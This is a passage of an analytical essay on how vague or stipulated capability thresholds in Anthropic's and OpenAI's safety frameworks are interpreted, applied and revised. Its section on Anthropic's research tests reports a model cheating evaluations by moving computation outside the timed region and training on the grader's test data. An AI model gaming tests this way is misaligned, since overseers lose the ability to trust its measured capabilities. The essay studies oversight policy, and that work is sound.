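The vague terms hardly mattered for Mythos Preview. If the staff Anthropic interviewed were right that AI gave them little help, AI was not substantially responsible on any acceptable reading, and the model was below this part of the threshold. If they were wrong, Anthropic made a factual mistake. The vague terms will matter more if progress speeds up while AI leads a large share of the research. Claude already led about a quarter of it in August, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is a substantial part.

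### Any reading or all readings

Supervaluationists can describe a borderline model, but a developer also has to decide whether to apply the stronger safeguards to it. There are two obvious rules:

- Any reading: the duties apply as soon as one acceptable sharpening gives "crossed".
- All readings: the duties apply only when every acceptable sharpening gives "crossed".

In the example, the any-reading rule applies the duties from release B, and the all-readings rule from release D.

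Supervaluationism is neutral between the all-readings rule and the any-reading rule. "This model crosses" and "this model is below the threshold" are each true only if true on every sharpening, so neither is true of a borderline model. Such a model therefore triggers safeguards if a company promises to go without them *only while its models are below*, but not if it promises them *when a model crosses*. The choice between these promises has to depend on how bad it would be to act too early or too late. When a missed crossing is much worse than an unnecessary precaution, the any-reading rule is the better choice, for the same reason that an epistemicist would want a buffer.

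The rule can be burdensome, though, because the clause has several vague terms. If four terms have two acceptable readings each, the whole clause has up to 16, and the duties apply if even one of them gives "crossed". That one may read every term in the way that most favors "crossed". The all-readings rule has the opposite weakness, since a single reading that gives "not crossed" can hold up the safeguards. The compromise of going by most readings requires counting them, and nobody knows how to do that. "At least 33%" and "at least 34%" could count as two readings or practically one.

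Anthropic's clause includes some of the any-reading rule. Anthropic needs only to "observe or expect" a doubling, and AI's role in it needs only to be plausible. The clause's opening sentence is stricter and refers to reasons that "likely" relate to automation. But the sentence with "plausible" should take priority, because it explains when Anthropic would consider the condition met.

Acting early would also burden Anthropic less than it would have under its old policy. According to Williams and Freund, that policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because it would then have needed very costly protections or even a pause. The duties in its current company plan are milder, and include research projects on security, better logs of AI development and Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic was already pursuing some of them when it wrote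 the clause. It could adopt the any-reading rule for these duties without stopping its work.

The theory also limits how long a reviewer can keep choosing convenient readings. Suppose a reviewer clears release B because AI's share is less than a third, then clears C because it is less than half. Each verdict is defensible, but no acceptable reading clears D. A reviewer who switches readings this way is in effect following the all-readings rule and eventually has to report a crossing. This limit holds only as long as nobody adds a new reading to the acceptable ones.

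### Who decides which readings are acceptable

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on how to interpret its policy. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the officer and the chief executive also propose changes, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A third party reviews compliance about once a year, but it checks procedures, not substantive outcomes, so it could confirm that the right people made a determination without checking whether they read "substantially" too generously. Williams and Freund conclude that until stronger outside review exists, the company will in effect be "grading its own homework".

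At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports, and staff can report possible violations to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. Employees could therefore object to a strange reading, although most of them share the company's interest in the result.

At the time of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's second threshold for biological weapons, CB-2, applied to models that could "significantly help" certain groups develop weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic admitted in the card that on "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already met this threshold, because they made such people generally more productive. It set that reading aside as unrelated to the danger it had in mind and said it would probably revise the text. It did so in May, and as of version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold only if it can substitute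 for scarce, world-leading specialists.

Anthropic's purpose was a good reason to prefer the narrower reading, since a threshold that almost every model meets would not help anyone decide which models need more protection. Anthropic also disclosed the problem when it could have kept quiet. Still, it ruled out the literal reading after a model had met it. If that reading was acceptable under the old text, the any-reading rule would have required Anthropic to apply the duties until it changed the policy. Outsiders would trust such decisions more easily if developers listed their accepted readings before testing a model, or let someone else decide disputed cases.

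This does not mean that outsiders should have the final word on everything. Anthropic knows best which of two meanings it intended, so it has a strong claim to resolve ambiguity. Its claim to choose between sharpenings is weaker, because its earlier intentions by definition did not settle that choice, and other people have since relied on its promise.

### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Some models had plainly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as its example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still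 unclear, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

This looks like the supervaluationist's gap, where it is neither true that a model has crossed the threshold nor true that it is below it. But Anthropic mainly blamed the immature science of testing models. A better trial could show how much a model helps an amateur in a laboratory, so much of the zone consists of missing evidence. The zone is vague only to the extent that people who knew the exact result would still disagree about whether the help was "significant". Despite its name, little of it seems to be ambiguity in the sense of two distinct meanings.

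In such cases Anthropic took a precautionary approach and put the safeguards in place, much as the any-reading rule would require. It found a drawback that the philosophical theory does not predict. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other developers and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the argument. If a developer declares a threshold crossed as soon as one reading allows it, sceptics can answer that on other readings it has not been crossed.

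A developer could avoid this by using the two rules for different purposes. To protect against delay, it could add its own safeguards once any acceptable reading gives "crossed", and announce that at least one reading does. It could wait to state without qualification that a model *has* crossed until every acceptable reading agrees, so that the statement would be hard to dispute.

### Vagueness about the acceptable readings

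The strongest objection is that "acceptable" is vague too. In the example, a quarter was an acceptable reading of "substantially" and 20% was not, so release A was below the threshold on every reading. But someone could defend 24%, then 23%, and so on down. If the acceptable readings have no sharp limit, the any-reading rule has no sharp point at which it begins to apply, and the sorites argument recurs, this time about which readings are acceptable.

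Fine accepts this higher-order vagueness and responds by repeating the construction. A choice of sharpenings can be more or less acceptable, so he considers sets of sharpenings, then sets of those sets, and so on without end. A sentence is true outright if it is true on all admissible ways of drawing these boundaries. This gives a consistent logic for "definitely", but a reviewer cannot use it to make a decision, because every boundary depends on another at the next level.

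One reply is that the vagueness has limits. Nobody would call 1% of the credit substantial, and hardly anyone would deny that 60% is. A forced march through the readings will therefore eventually reach one that is plainly absurd, just as a march through the models eventually reaches one that has plainly crossed the threshold. The reply is sound, but it leaves a wide range of readings open to argument, and a developer under commercial pressure has reason to use the whole range.

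A developer could instead publish a short, fixed list of readings and apply the any-reading rule to those alone. The rule would then give a definite answer whenever the facts were clear, and nobody could add or remove a reading after seeing a model's results. But if the listed readings of "substantially" were a quarter, a third and a half, the duties would begin at exactly 25%. The developer would have stipulated a cut-off and would need to explain why it chose that number.

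## Stipulated cut-offs in OpenAI's framework and in proposals for law

Lawmakers often choose exact numbers without proving that they are the right ones. Legislators set the voting age at 18 without believing that judgment improves overnight on an eighteenth birthday, and nobody thinks a 30 mph speed limit means that driving becomes dangerous at 31. Nearby numbers would have worked about as well, but having no number would have been worse, because officials would have to assess each voter's maturity and each driver's safety individually.

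A stipulated cut-off also blocks the sorites argument without any theory of vagueness. Suppose a company decides to halt development at a score of 170 on its capability index. The tolerance premise then fails at 170, because development may continue at 169.9 but not at 170. A reviewer on a forced march can justify treating the two models differently, because the company chose 170 in advance and only one of them has reached it.

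### Why have a line, and why put it here?

Critics will call 170 arbitrary. They may be asking why the company needs an exact line at all, or why it put the line at 170 and not 171. An exact line is easy to defend if a vaguer standard would let reviewers put off the decision forever. It is harder to fully justify 170, because there may be good reasons to pick a number between 160 and 180 and no reason to prefer one number in that range to another.

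The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes separated these questions in a 1928 dissent about a Kentucky tax that applied only to mortgages running for more than five years. He wrote that such a line looks arbitrary by itself, since it could just as well be a little to one side. But once people see that there has to be a line and that logic cannot fix its place, they should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". By this standard, a cut-off of 170 is open to serious objection if models become dangerous at 120, but not merely because 171 would work equally well.

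Exact rules sometimes give the wrong result, as the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Every rule generalises, so it covers some cases that its purpose doesn't and misses some that its purpose does. A speed limit restrains a good driver on an empty road and lets a bad one drive just under the limit in fog. An instruction to drive safely would fit the purpose better, but only if drivers were good judges of their own safety. On Schauer's account, people adopt rules and accept some wrong results partly because they don't trust whoever would otherwise judge each case. This is a strong argument for exact rules when AI developers are judging their own models and have a lot of money at stake.

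Timothy Endicott, another legal philosopher, is more doubtful about precision. *Vagueness in Law* (2000) discusses a 1994 British statute on raves, open-air parties where loud music at night is likely to cause "serious distress" to people nearby. Endicott imagines a million organisers on trial, each of whom played the music imperceptibly more quietly than the one before. The first is plainly guilty and the last plainly innocent, but a court that treats neighbouring cases alike has no point at which to stop convicting. Endicott thinks the law leaves some of these cases open and that judges have a duty to decide them anyway.

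A decibel limit would give the court an exact cut-off, but it would be arbitrary in a different way because it would ignore how long the party lasted and how far away people lived. The statute combined an exact criterion, a minimum of 100 people at the gathering, with a vague one, "serious distress".

### The exact and vague parts of OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement are a similar mixture. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, still seems to be in force. OpenAI used almost the same wording as version 2 for the Critical cybersecurity threshold when it applied the framework to Astra in September 2026.

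OpenAI's framework gives two signs of Critical self-improvement. The first, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", specifies no exact quantity. The second is a "generational" improvement, such as the one from OpenAI o1 to OpenAI o3, in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months". The fraction and the year are exact, but the cut-off is only as exact as the estimate of how long a generation took in 2024. OpenAI's example of a generation sped up to four weeks implies about 20 weeks, but the public dates for o1 and o3 allow other estimates.

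| Start | End | Time taken | One-fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview released, 12 September 2024 | o3 announced, 20 December 2024 | 14 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| Full o1 released, 5 December 2024 | o3 released, 16 April 2025 | 19 weeks | 3.8 weeks |
| o1-preview released, 12 September 2024 | o3 released, 16 April 2025 | 31 weeks | 6.2 weeks |

The middle row comes closest to OpenAI's four weeks, although most of that period fell in 2025. A new generation that took five weeks would be fast enough by the last row and too slow by the other two.

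"Generational" is worse, because OpenAI has given one example and no way to decide whether a later improvement is equivalent to it. If the company releases many small updates, perhaps none of them will clearly count as a new generation, even if the last model is much more capable than the first. A reviewer would have to add the updates together and decide when they amount to an improvement equivalent to the one from o1 to o3.

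When the threshold applies depends heavily on how "several months" is read. At five times the 2024 pace, three months contain 15 months of progress at the old rate, and six months contain 30. Both are ordinary readings of "several", but the longer one allows more than a year of extra progress before the threshold applies. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* takes the longer reading and objects that the threshold comes too late. It also questions whether anyone could reliably detect a fivefold speed-up. Even one of the better-measured trends, how quickly algorithms for the first stage of training become more efficient, is uncertain by about a factor of three, with Epoch AI's 95% interval running from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

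Even so, an exact multiplier can be easy to apply when the measured speed-up is far enough from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the speed-up. These findings are taken from Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). If OpenAI had the same result, it could say with some confidence that it was below five times, however a generation is defined. The estimate is much less help with Anthropic's own threshold of doubled progress, which falls in the middle of the interval. Outsiders also cannot check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

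### OpenAI's verdicts

In April 2025, OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini were below the High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, does not. OpenAI calls Astra the first model it is deploying *externally* that meets High, so an unreleased model could have met it earlier.

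A reviewer who followed the tolerance premise could never have reported this crossing. OpenAI even put the boundary between two models in the same release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for admitting the result, but did not expect its extra monitoring and alignment checks to be enough in a case where they mattered most.

It helps that crossing the High threshold has mild consequences. For self-improvement, the framework specifically requires a set of security controls at High, whereas it requires a halt at Critical. The system card has sections on the evaluations used for the Critical thresholds in biology and cybersecurity, but its sections for self-improvement cover evaluations for High and "additional informational assessments". OpenAI's way of detecting High in self-improvement is thus much more developed than its way of detecting Critical.

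High has vague parts too, because it compares a model with a "highly performant" mid-career engineer assisting each researcher. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reported in September that, by OpenAI's account, AI agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked. If those were days of good mid-career engineering, each researcher already had the equivalent of three assistants, two months before OpenAI put a released model at High. Perhaps the agents' work was less valuable than that, or an internal model did much of it. The count of days is fairly exact, but whether it amounts to High depends on what kind of engineer would have produced them.

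In July, several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that a hack by OpenAI's models appeared to show that the models had already crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI first announced that it could not "rule out" Critical capabilities, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra had them. One of the threshold's two definitions requires working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Experts could agree about what the models had done in July and still disagree about whether it met the requirement of "many" systems.

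The promised halt to development is vague as well. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported a temporary slowdown in development that included a two-week pause in reinforcement-learning training on the company's latest models intended for release. That may satisfy the promise if OpenAI specified adequate safeguards during it. But a pause in one kind of training is less than most readers would expect from the word "halt", and an exact threshold would not have prevented that mismatch.

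### A halt at two months of work

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a more exact line, under which development would halt when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months, and an independent body would decide when that happens. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed skilled people on a set of tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and estimated the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time.

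The number comes from a guess that a good researcher without AI needs about two months to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, will accept. The post concedes that two months is "somewhat arbitrary" but, like Holmes, defends the principle of committing to something concrete.

METR's latest results allow an estimate of when models would reach the line. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons are measured in working time, so the two-month line is about 333 hours, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. Going from 27 hours to 333 takes about 3.6 doublings (log₂(333/27)). At 3.6 months each, that is 13 months, so a public model would reach the line around December 2027. The date changes a lot under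 other assumptions.

| Assumption | Horizon now | Line | Months to the line | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working hours, METR's November figures | 27 hours | 333 hours | 13 | December 2027 |
| Every hour in two calendar months | 27 hours | 1,461 hours | 21 | August 2028 |
| Doubling every 7 months, METR's older estimate | 27 hours | 333 hours | 25 | End of 2028 |
| Starting point projected from METR's older tasks | 75 hours | 333 hours | 8 | July 2027 |

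The second row is confusing because "two months" could mean calendar time or working time. The post's forecast was a halt in roughly two years, at a doubling time of about 3.5 months. That fits a start at 12 hours, METR's early 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, if "two months" includes nights and weekends. If it includes only working hours, the same start gives about 17 months.

The last row shows the effect of changing the tasks. If the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February had doubled every 3.6 months, the leading models would have reached about 75 hours by November. METR measured no more than 27, but on a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks. In an earlier revision, METR had added longer tasks and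 removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on that revision, notes that the estimated pace of progress became much faster. If a law referred only to "METR's time horizon", METR could move the line by revising its tasks, even unintentionally.

Some of the gap between 75 and 27 hours may be noise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that METR had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for these were often guesses. At the current pace, models take 13 months to get from the bottom of that interval to the top, which is also how long they would need to get from 27 hours to the line. A halt rule therefore has to specify which estimate counts. If the new figure had an equally wide interval and the rule used its upper end, the halt would come in about four months, in March 2027.

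The longer tasks should reduce this uncertainty for now, but measuring horizons near two months will be expensive. Timing three people on each of ten tasks of that length would take 10,000 hours of skilled work, or five years for one person. METR could estimate the times instead, but then the position of an exact line would depend on guesses.

### A line in training compute

Anthropic (2026) proposed a more easily measured cut-off in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations for governments published in June. The duties would apply to a developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

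A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, without having to define a mid-career engineer or run a test that the model might fail on purpose. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or just over 10²⁵, operations.

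But the compute line is used for an easier task than the two-month line. It determines which companies have to test their models and publish the results, not whether any model can automate research. It also has the faults that Schauer would expect. A company that earns $400 million and spends $900 million would be exempt however large its models were, while a large company would be covered even if its model did nothing dangerous.

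Anthropic's proposal returns to vague terms in the duties it would place on covered companies. The deadline for risk reports is exact, at least one every six months, but a company would also have to publish a system card for any widely released model that is "materially more capable" in one of the listed dangers than those it has already deployed. It would have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but that period could start from facts that would give the company a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. Lawmakers who adopted the proposal would still need someone to make these judgments.

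### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed another kind of exact rule, a waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait between training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" and using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

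Deciding which models have to wait is harder than counting the days. A regulator applying a phrase like "much stronger" would need to know how much stronger and by what measure. The baseline matters too, as it does in Anthropic's clause on "significantly more capable" models. Small gains would add up if lawmakers compared each model with the last one that *triggered* a wait.

Anthropic's voluntary trigger is stronger in this respect because it seems to cover any advance, however small. But "the frontier" could mean Anthropic's own best model or the best in the industry, and a model that was only Anthropic's best would have to wait on the first reading but not the second. It may also be hard to say when training has finished, since developers often train a model further after they start using it.

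The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the number of days. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that dangerous capabilities are six generations of Claude away once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. Both delays would probably be shorter in practice, because a developer could continue its research with older models while it waited.

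This "why here?" objection is a good one because 14 and 90 days are far enough apart to make a difference to safety, even though nobody could say why the wait should be 14 days and not 15. Amodei does not present 14 days as final. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the delay could grow over time, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

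### Stopping just short

Any exact cut-off gives people a reason to stay just on the side that suits them. In France, many labour regulations begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found unusually many firms with just under 50. An AI developer could likewise stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or keep a model at a horizon of 330 hours and run thousands of copies of it.

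A cut-off is sometimes meant to make developers stop short of it. A developer that never builds a model with a two-month horizon has complied with the halt proposal, and if a 330-hour horizon is already too dangerous, the cut-off is too high. The problem is more serious when a developer lowers the measurement without lowering the danger. It might use less computing power in training but let the model think for much longer on each task, or make little effort to find out what the model can do.

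A vague standard can help to catch such cases. The European Union's AI Act combines one with the same number as Anthropic's proposal. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have the capabilities that bring extra duties, but its developer can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line. Regulators can therefore use the number for ordinary cases and still deal with a developer that has stopped suspiciously close to it. However, disputes about vague words return for the few models that are contested or designated.

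### Drifting proxies

A measurement can become a worse guide to danger over time, as training compute does when algorithms improve. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in the illustration in Anthropic's own policy. After two years, a model trained with just under the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would be as capable as one that needs nearly 9 × 10²⁵ today. Anthropic's proposal allows for this by having a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, and Anthropic says that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

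Time horizons can also overstate a model's research ability. METR's longest horizons come from tasks whose answers a computer can check, whereas a NeurIPS paper also requires a researcher to choose a worthwhile question. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A model might therefore reach 333 hours on checkable tasks and still be unable to do two months of open-ended research. Lewis (2026) argues more generally, in *General capability*, that every measure of AI capability tracks something related to capability but not identical to it, so equal steps on a scale need not be equal improvements.

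These are reasons to choose carefully what crossing the line triggers. If it triggered an outside review and a temporary pause, a misleading measurement would delay work by a few weeks. An indefinite halt would make the same error far more damaging and give the developer a much stronger case for ignoring the rule. A line could also have an expiry date, so that a regulator had to show that the measure was still informative before renewing the line. Anthropic's models exceeded several of the pass marks on its own tests, which suggests that a measure may need replacing quite soon.

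### Rewriting the line

A company that stipulates its own cut-off can also change it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI for removing persuasion from its risk categories in version 2, although version 1 had given it a Critical threshold. The current framework also lets OpenAI reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the reduction publicly, judge for itself that the reduction did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

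Replacing vague words with numbers would make it easier to see when a company weakens its promise, though it would not stop the company from doing so. If OpenAI changed "one-fifth" to "one-tenth", everyone could see that it had weakened its promise. If its reviewers began to read "several months" as six months instead of three, the text would stay the same and outsiders might never find out. Law adds another protection because a developer cannot amend a statute alone, though it can lobby for an amendment.

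Some revision is desirable because the proxies behind a fixed cut-off would soon stop tracking what they are meant to measure. A developer could make a stricter cut-off take effect at once and apply a looser one only to models whose training begins after the announcement. The developer could then correct a badly placed cut-off, but could not loosen it to exempt a model that was about to cross it.

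## Pass marks that Anthropic set, saw exceeded and stopped using

A company can make a cut-off ineffective without moving it, by deciding that the measurement no longer counts. Anthropic did this in early 2026 with a set of automated research tests. It had a good reason, since the tests had become too easy to be very informative, but the exact pass marks it had set then had no effect on its verdicts.

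### The tasks and their marks

Anthropic used the tests to assess models against its older, lower threshold for entry-level research work. In one group of six tasks, a model improves machine-learning code or builds a program from a specification. Anthropic had expert reference solutions for most of these tasks, and it estimated how long a human expert would need to reach certain scores. In the kernel task, a model speeds up low-level code that does heavy calculations. Anthropic equated a speedup of 4 times with about one hour of expert work, 200 times with 8 hours and 300 times with 40 hours.

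A second group consists of small research projects, some scaled down from work that Anthropic's researchers had done. Anthropic combined the results into one score and set the pass mark at 0.6, low enough for it to be confident that any model scoring below that could not do an entry-level researcher's job.

In April, Anthropic published these results for three models:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mark and expert time |
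| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel, best speedup | 252× | 190× (427× with an experimental scaffold) | 399× | 200× (8 hours), 300× (40 hours) |
| Forecasting, error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Training a small language model, average speedup | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | 4× (4 to 8 hours) |
| Training a four-legged robot, best score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 (4 hours) |
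| Writing a compiler, hard tests passed | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% (40 hours) |
| Second group, combined score | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 (no time given) |

Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview exceeded the top human marks on all the tasks, but its own table shows that the model fell short of the mark on the compiler task.

The marks are exact, but someone still has to decide which result to compare with which mark. In February, the formal mark for the kernel task was a 100-fold speedup, between the one-hour and eight-hour levels. Opus 4.6 passed that mark with the standard scaffold but missed the eight-hour level. With an experimental scaffold, it went well past the 40-hour level. Anthropic also ran every test 30 times and reported each model's best kernel result, which will usually be higher after 30 attempts than after five.

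Mythos Preview also found two new ways to cheat. In the language-model task, it moved the real computation outside the timed part of the program, and in the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these attempts and had people check all the top scores.

### How the tests lost their role

With Opus 4.6, Anthropic declared the first group of tests "saturated or close to saturated" and said it would discontinue them. It relied mainly on the staff survey instead. Two months later it reported the scores for Mythos Preview, but only to compare it with earlier models, noting that they were "not used for the RSP determination". Some of the tasks still appeared in the cards for Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic did not run the tests for Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them.

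### What passing and failing show

Anthropic called these rule-out tests. If a researcher's job requires a skill, a model that lacks it cannot do the job, so failing a test of that skill shows that the model is below the threshold. A model that passes may still be below the threshold because it lacks other skills the job requires.

Taken strictly, this means one failure is enough to clear a model, so Anthropic could have cleared Mythos Preview on its compiler score alone. It was right not to, because it described the skills only as "likely" prerequisites, and plenty of good researchers could not write a compiler for an unfamiliar language in a week. A model can also evidently fail an easier test and pass harder ones. Opus 4.6 failed a test that Anthropic considered easier than these, solving an average of 21.24 out of 45 difficult software problems, just short of the 22.5 required for a lower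 checkpoint.

Passing carries some information. Suppose a reviewer gives a model a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold, and every model above the threshold passes the test. If half the models below the threshold also pass, a pass raises the chance to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5), or about 18%. If 95% of them pass, the test is nearly useless, because a pass raises the chance to only about 10.5%.

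A reviewer who concludes that models below the threshold often pass the tests needs some other reason to think those models are below it. For Opus 4.6, that reason was mainly the staff survey, so the survey supported both the verdict that the model was below the threshold and the decision to disregard the tests.

### The default when no test can rule out a crossing

A rule-out test can either show that a model is below the threshold or be inconclusive. If reviewers treat an inconclusive result as "below", they will judge every model to be below the threshold, and the forced march will continue even after models have passed every test the company has.

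Critics thought Anthropic was already doing this. A post by thezvi complained that Claude was passing all the tests and that the company responded with surveys and then proceeded "based on vibes". The post also quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt to development. Chris Painter of METR, also quoted there, feared that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in" and asked whether society would wait to act until someone could show that a danger was fully real.

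Barnett was referring to the original policy. Under the policy in force in February, Anthropic would not have had to halt if a model crossed the threshold. It would have needed only a level of security that it already had and a written case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. It published that case regardless of its verdict on the threshold, as it had promised when it released Opus 4.5. Releasing Opus 4.6 was therefore reasonable, and thezvi agreed with the release.

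The verdict that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold is harder to defend. Anthropic was already meeting the requirements, so it could have treated the model as having crossed with almost no extra effort, as it had done with an earlier model and biological weapons. thezvi argued that Anthropic could not responsibly release a Claude Opus 5 without meeting the stricter safety rules for autonomy. Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold later that month and released Opus 5 in July.

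A sensible default depends on what the developer would have to do if the model had crossed the threshold. If it would have to write a report or keep better records, it should assume that the model has crossed until new evidence shows otherwise. A few saturated tests do not justify an indefinite halt, but they would justify a deadline for finding better evidence, so that the developer cannot use the lack of a test as a permanent reason to carry on.

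### Well-defined tasks and research

Anthropic replied that a model can do very well on tasks precise enough to serve as formal tests and still be unable to do a researcher's job. Staff thought Mythos Preview was worse than a junior colleague at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work.

Anthropic also had evidence beyond staff opinion. In its employees' coding use of Opus 4.6, it found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. METR later gave the argument some independent support in findings that Anthropic published in September. METR judged that current models are especially strong when a task has a clear measure of success and gives plenty of objective feedback. It tentatively thought that much AI research offers less feedback,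 at greater cost, and depends more on foresight and judgment.

The reply is probably correct about these models, but Anthropic could use it to dismiss almost any result. An exact pass mark requires a well-defined task, so a company could always answer that the model had only completed a well-defined task. To avoid this, Anthropic would need a test that resembles research closely enough for a pass to count.

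### CoBench

CoBench, a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's engineers faced, comes closer to this. A model grades each answer by comparing it with the cause that the engineers found. The pass mark is 85% because Anthropic would expect a full replacement for its research staff to score at least that, and thinks it might score "much higher".

thezvi gives three scores from the August Risk Report: 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. On a slightly larger set of problems in September, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Opus 5. Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was actually somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. It suggested that the model may have scored lower because it tended to run shorter investigations.

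The best of the three August scores is 22 points below the 85% mark, so CoBench can still distinguish current models from one that could replace the staff, though perhaps not for long. The best score rose by 8 points between the release of Mythos Preview in April and July 15, the date the August report covers. At that pace, a model would reach the mark around April 2027, but this estimate is very rough, especially as Mythos 5 scored lower than the model before it.

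Anthropic has published the 85% mark while models are still well below it, which will make it awkward to claim later that the mark was too low. But 85% is another rule-out mark, so reaching it would only remove one argument that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic has already left room to say that a true replacement would score higher. The test also covers only one part of research, finding out why something broke, and doesn't cover other parts such as choosing which experiment to run.

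The choice of problems also affects the mark. According to thezvi, Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. If there were originally 200 problems and Mythos Preview reliably solved 80, a score of 54.8% on the other 120 would correspond to about 73% on the full set. Leaving out easy problems makes it easier to tell strong models apart but lowers every score. If Anthropic did the same for each new generation of models, the scores could stay below 85% however capable the models became.

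### Fixing the consequence in advance

Anthropic has set aside or changed marks for other dangers as well. It tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without its safety training could carry out an online influence campaign. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. Those are fair criticisms, but Anthropic could have known before running the test that the targets were simulated.

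In a virology trial, biologists used a model to help them write instructions for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic had originally treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical mistakes out of 18 as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 mistakes, so the change did not affect that model's result. A later group averaging 3 would have fallen below the old threshold but not the new one.

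The invented cut-off of 170 could stop a forced march because reaching it meant a halt. Anthropic's research marks were just as exact, but it announced only "closer scrutiny" for a score above 0.6 on the second group. A reviewer can scrutinise a model closely and still repeat the last verdict, so the exact number only determined when the reviewer had to make a vague judgment.

Anthropic could have promised an outside review before releasing any model that scored above 0.6. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, which would have triggered the review. Instead, METR's outside reviews came out three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

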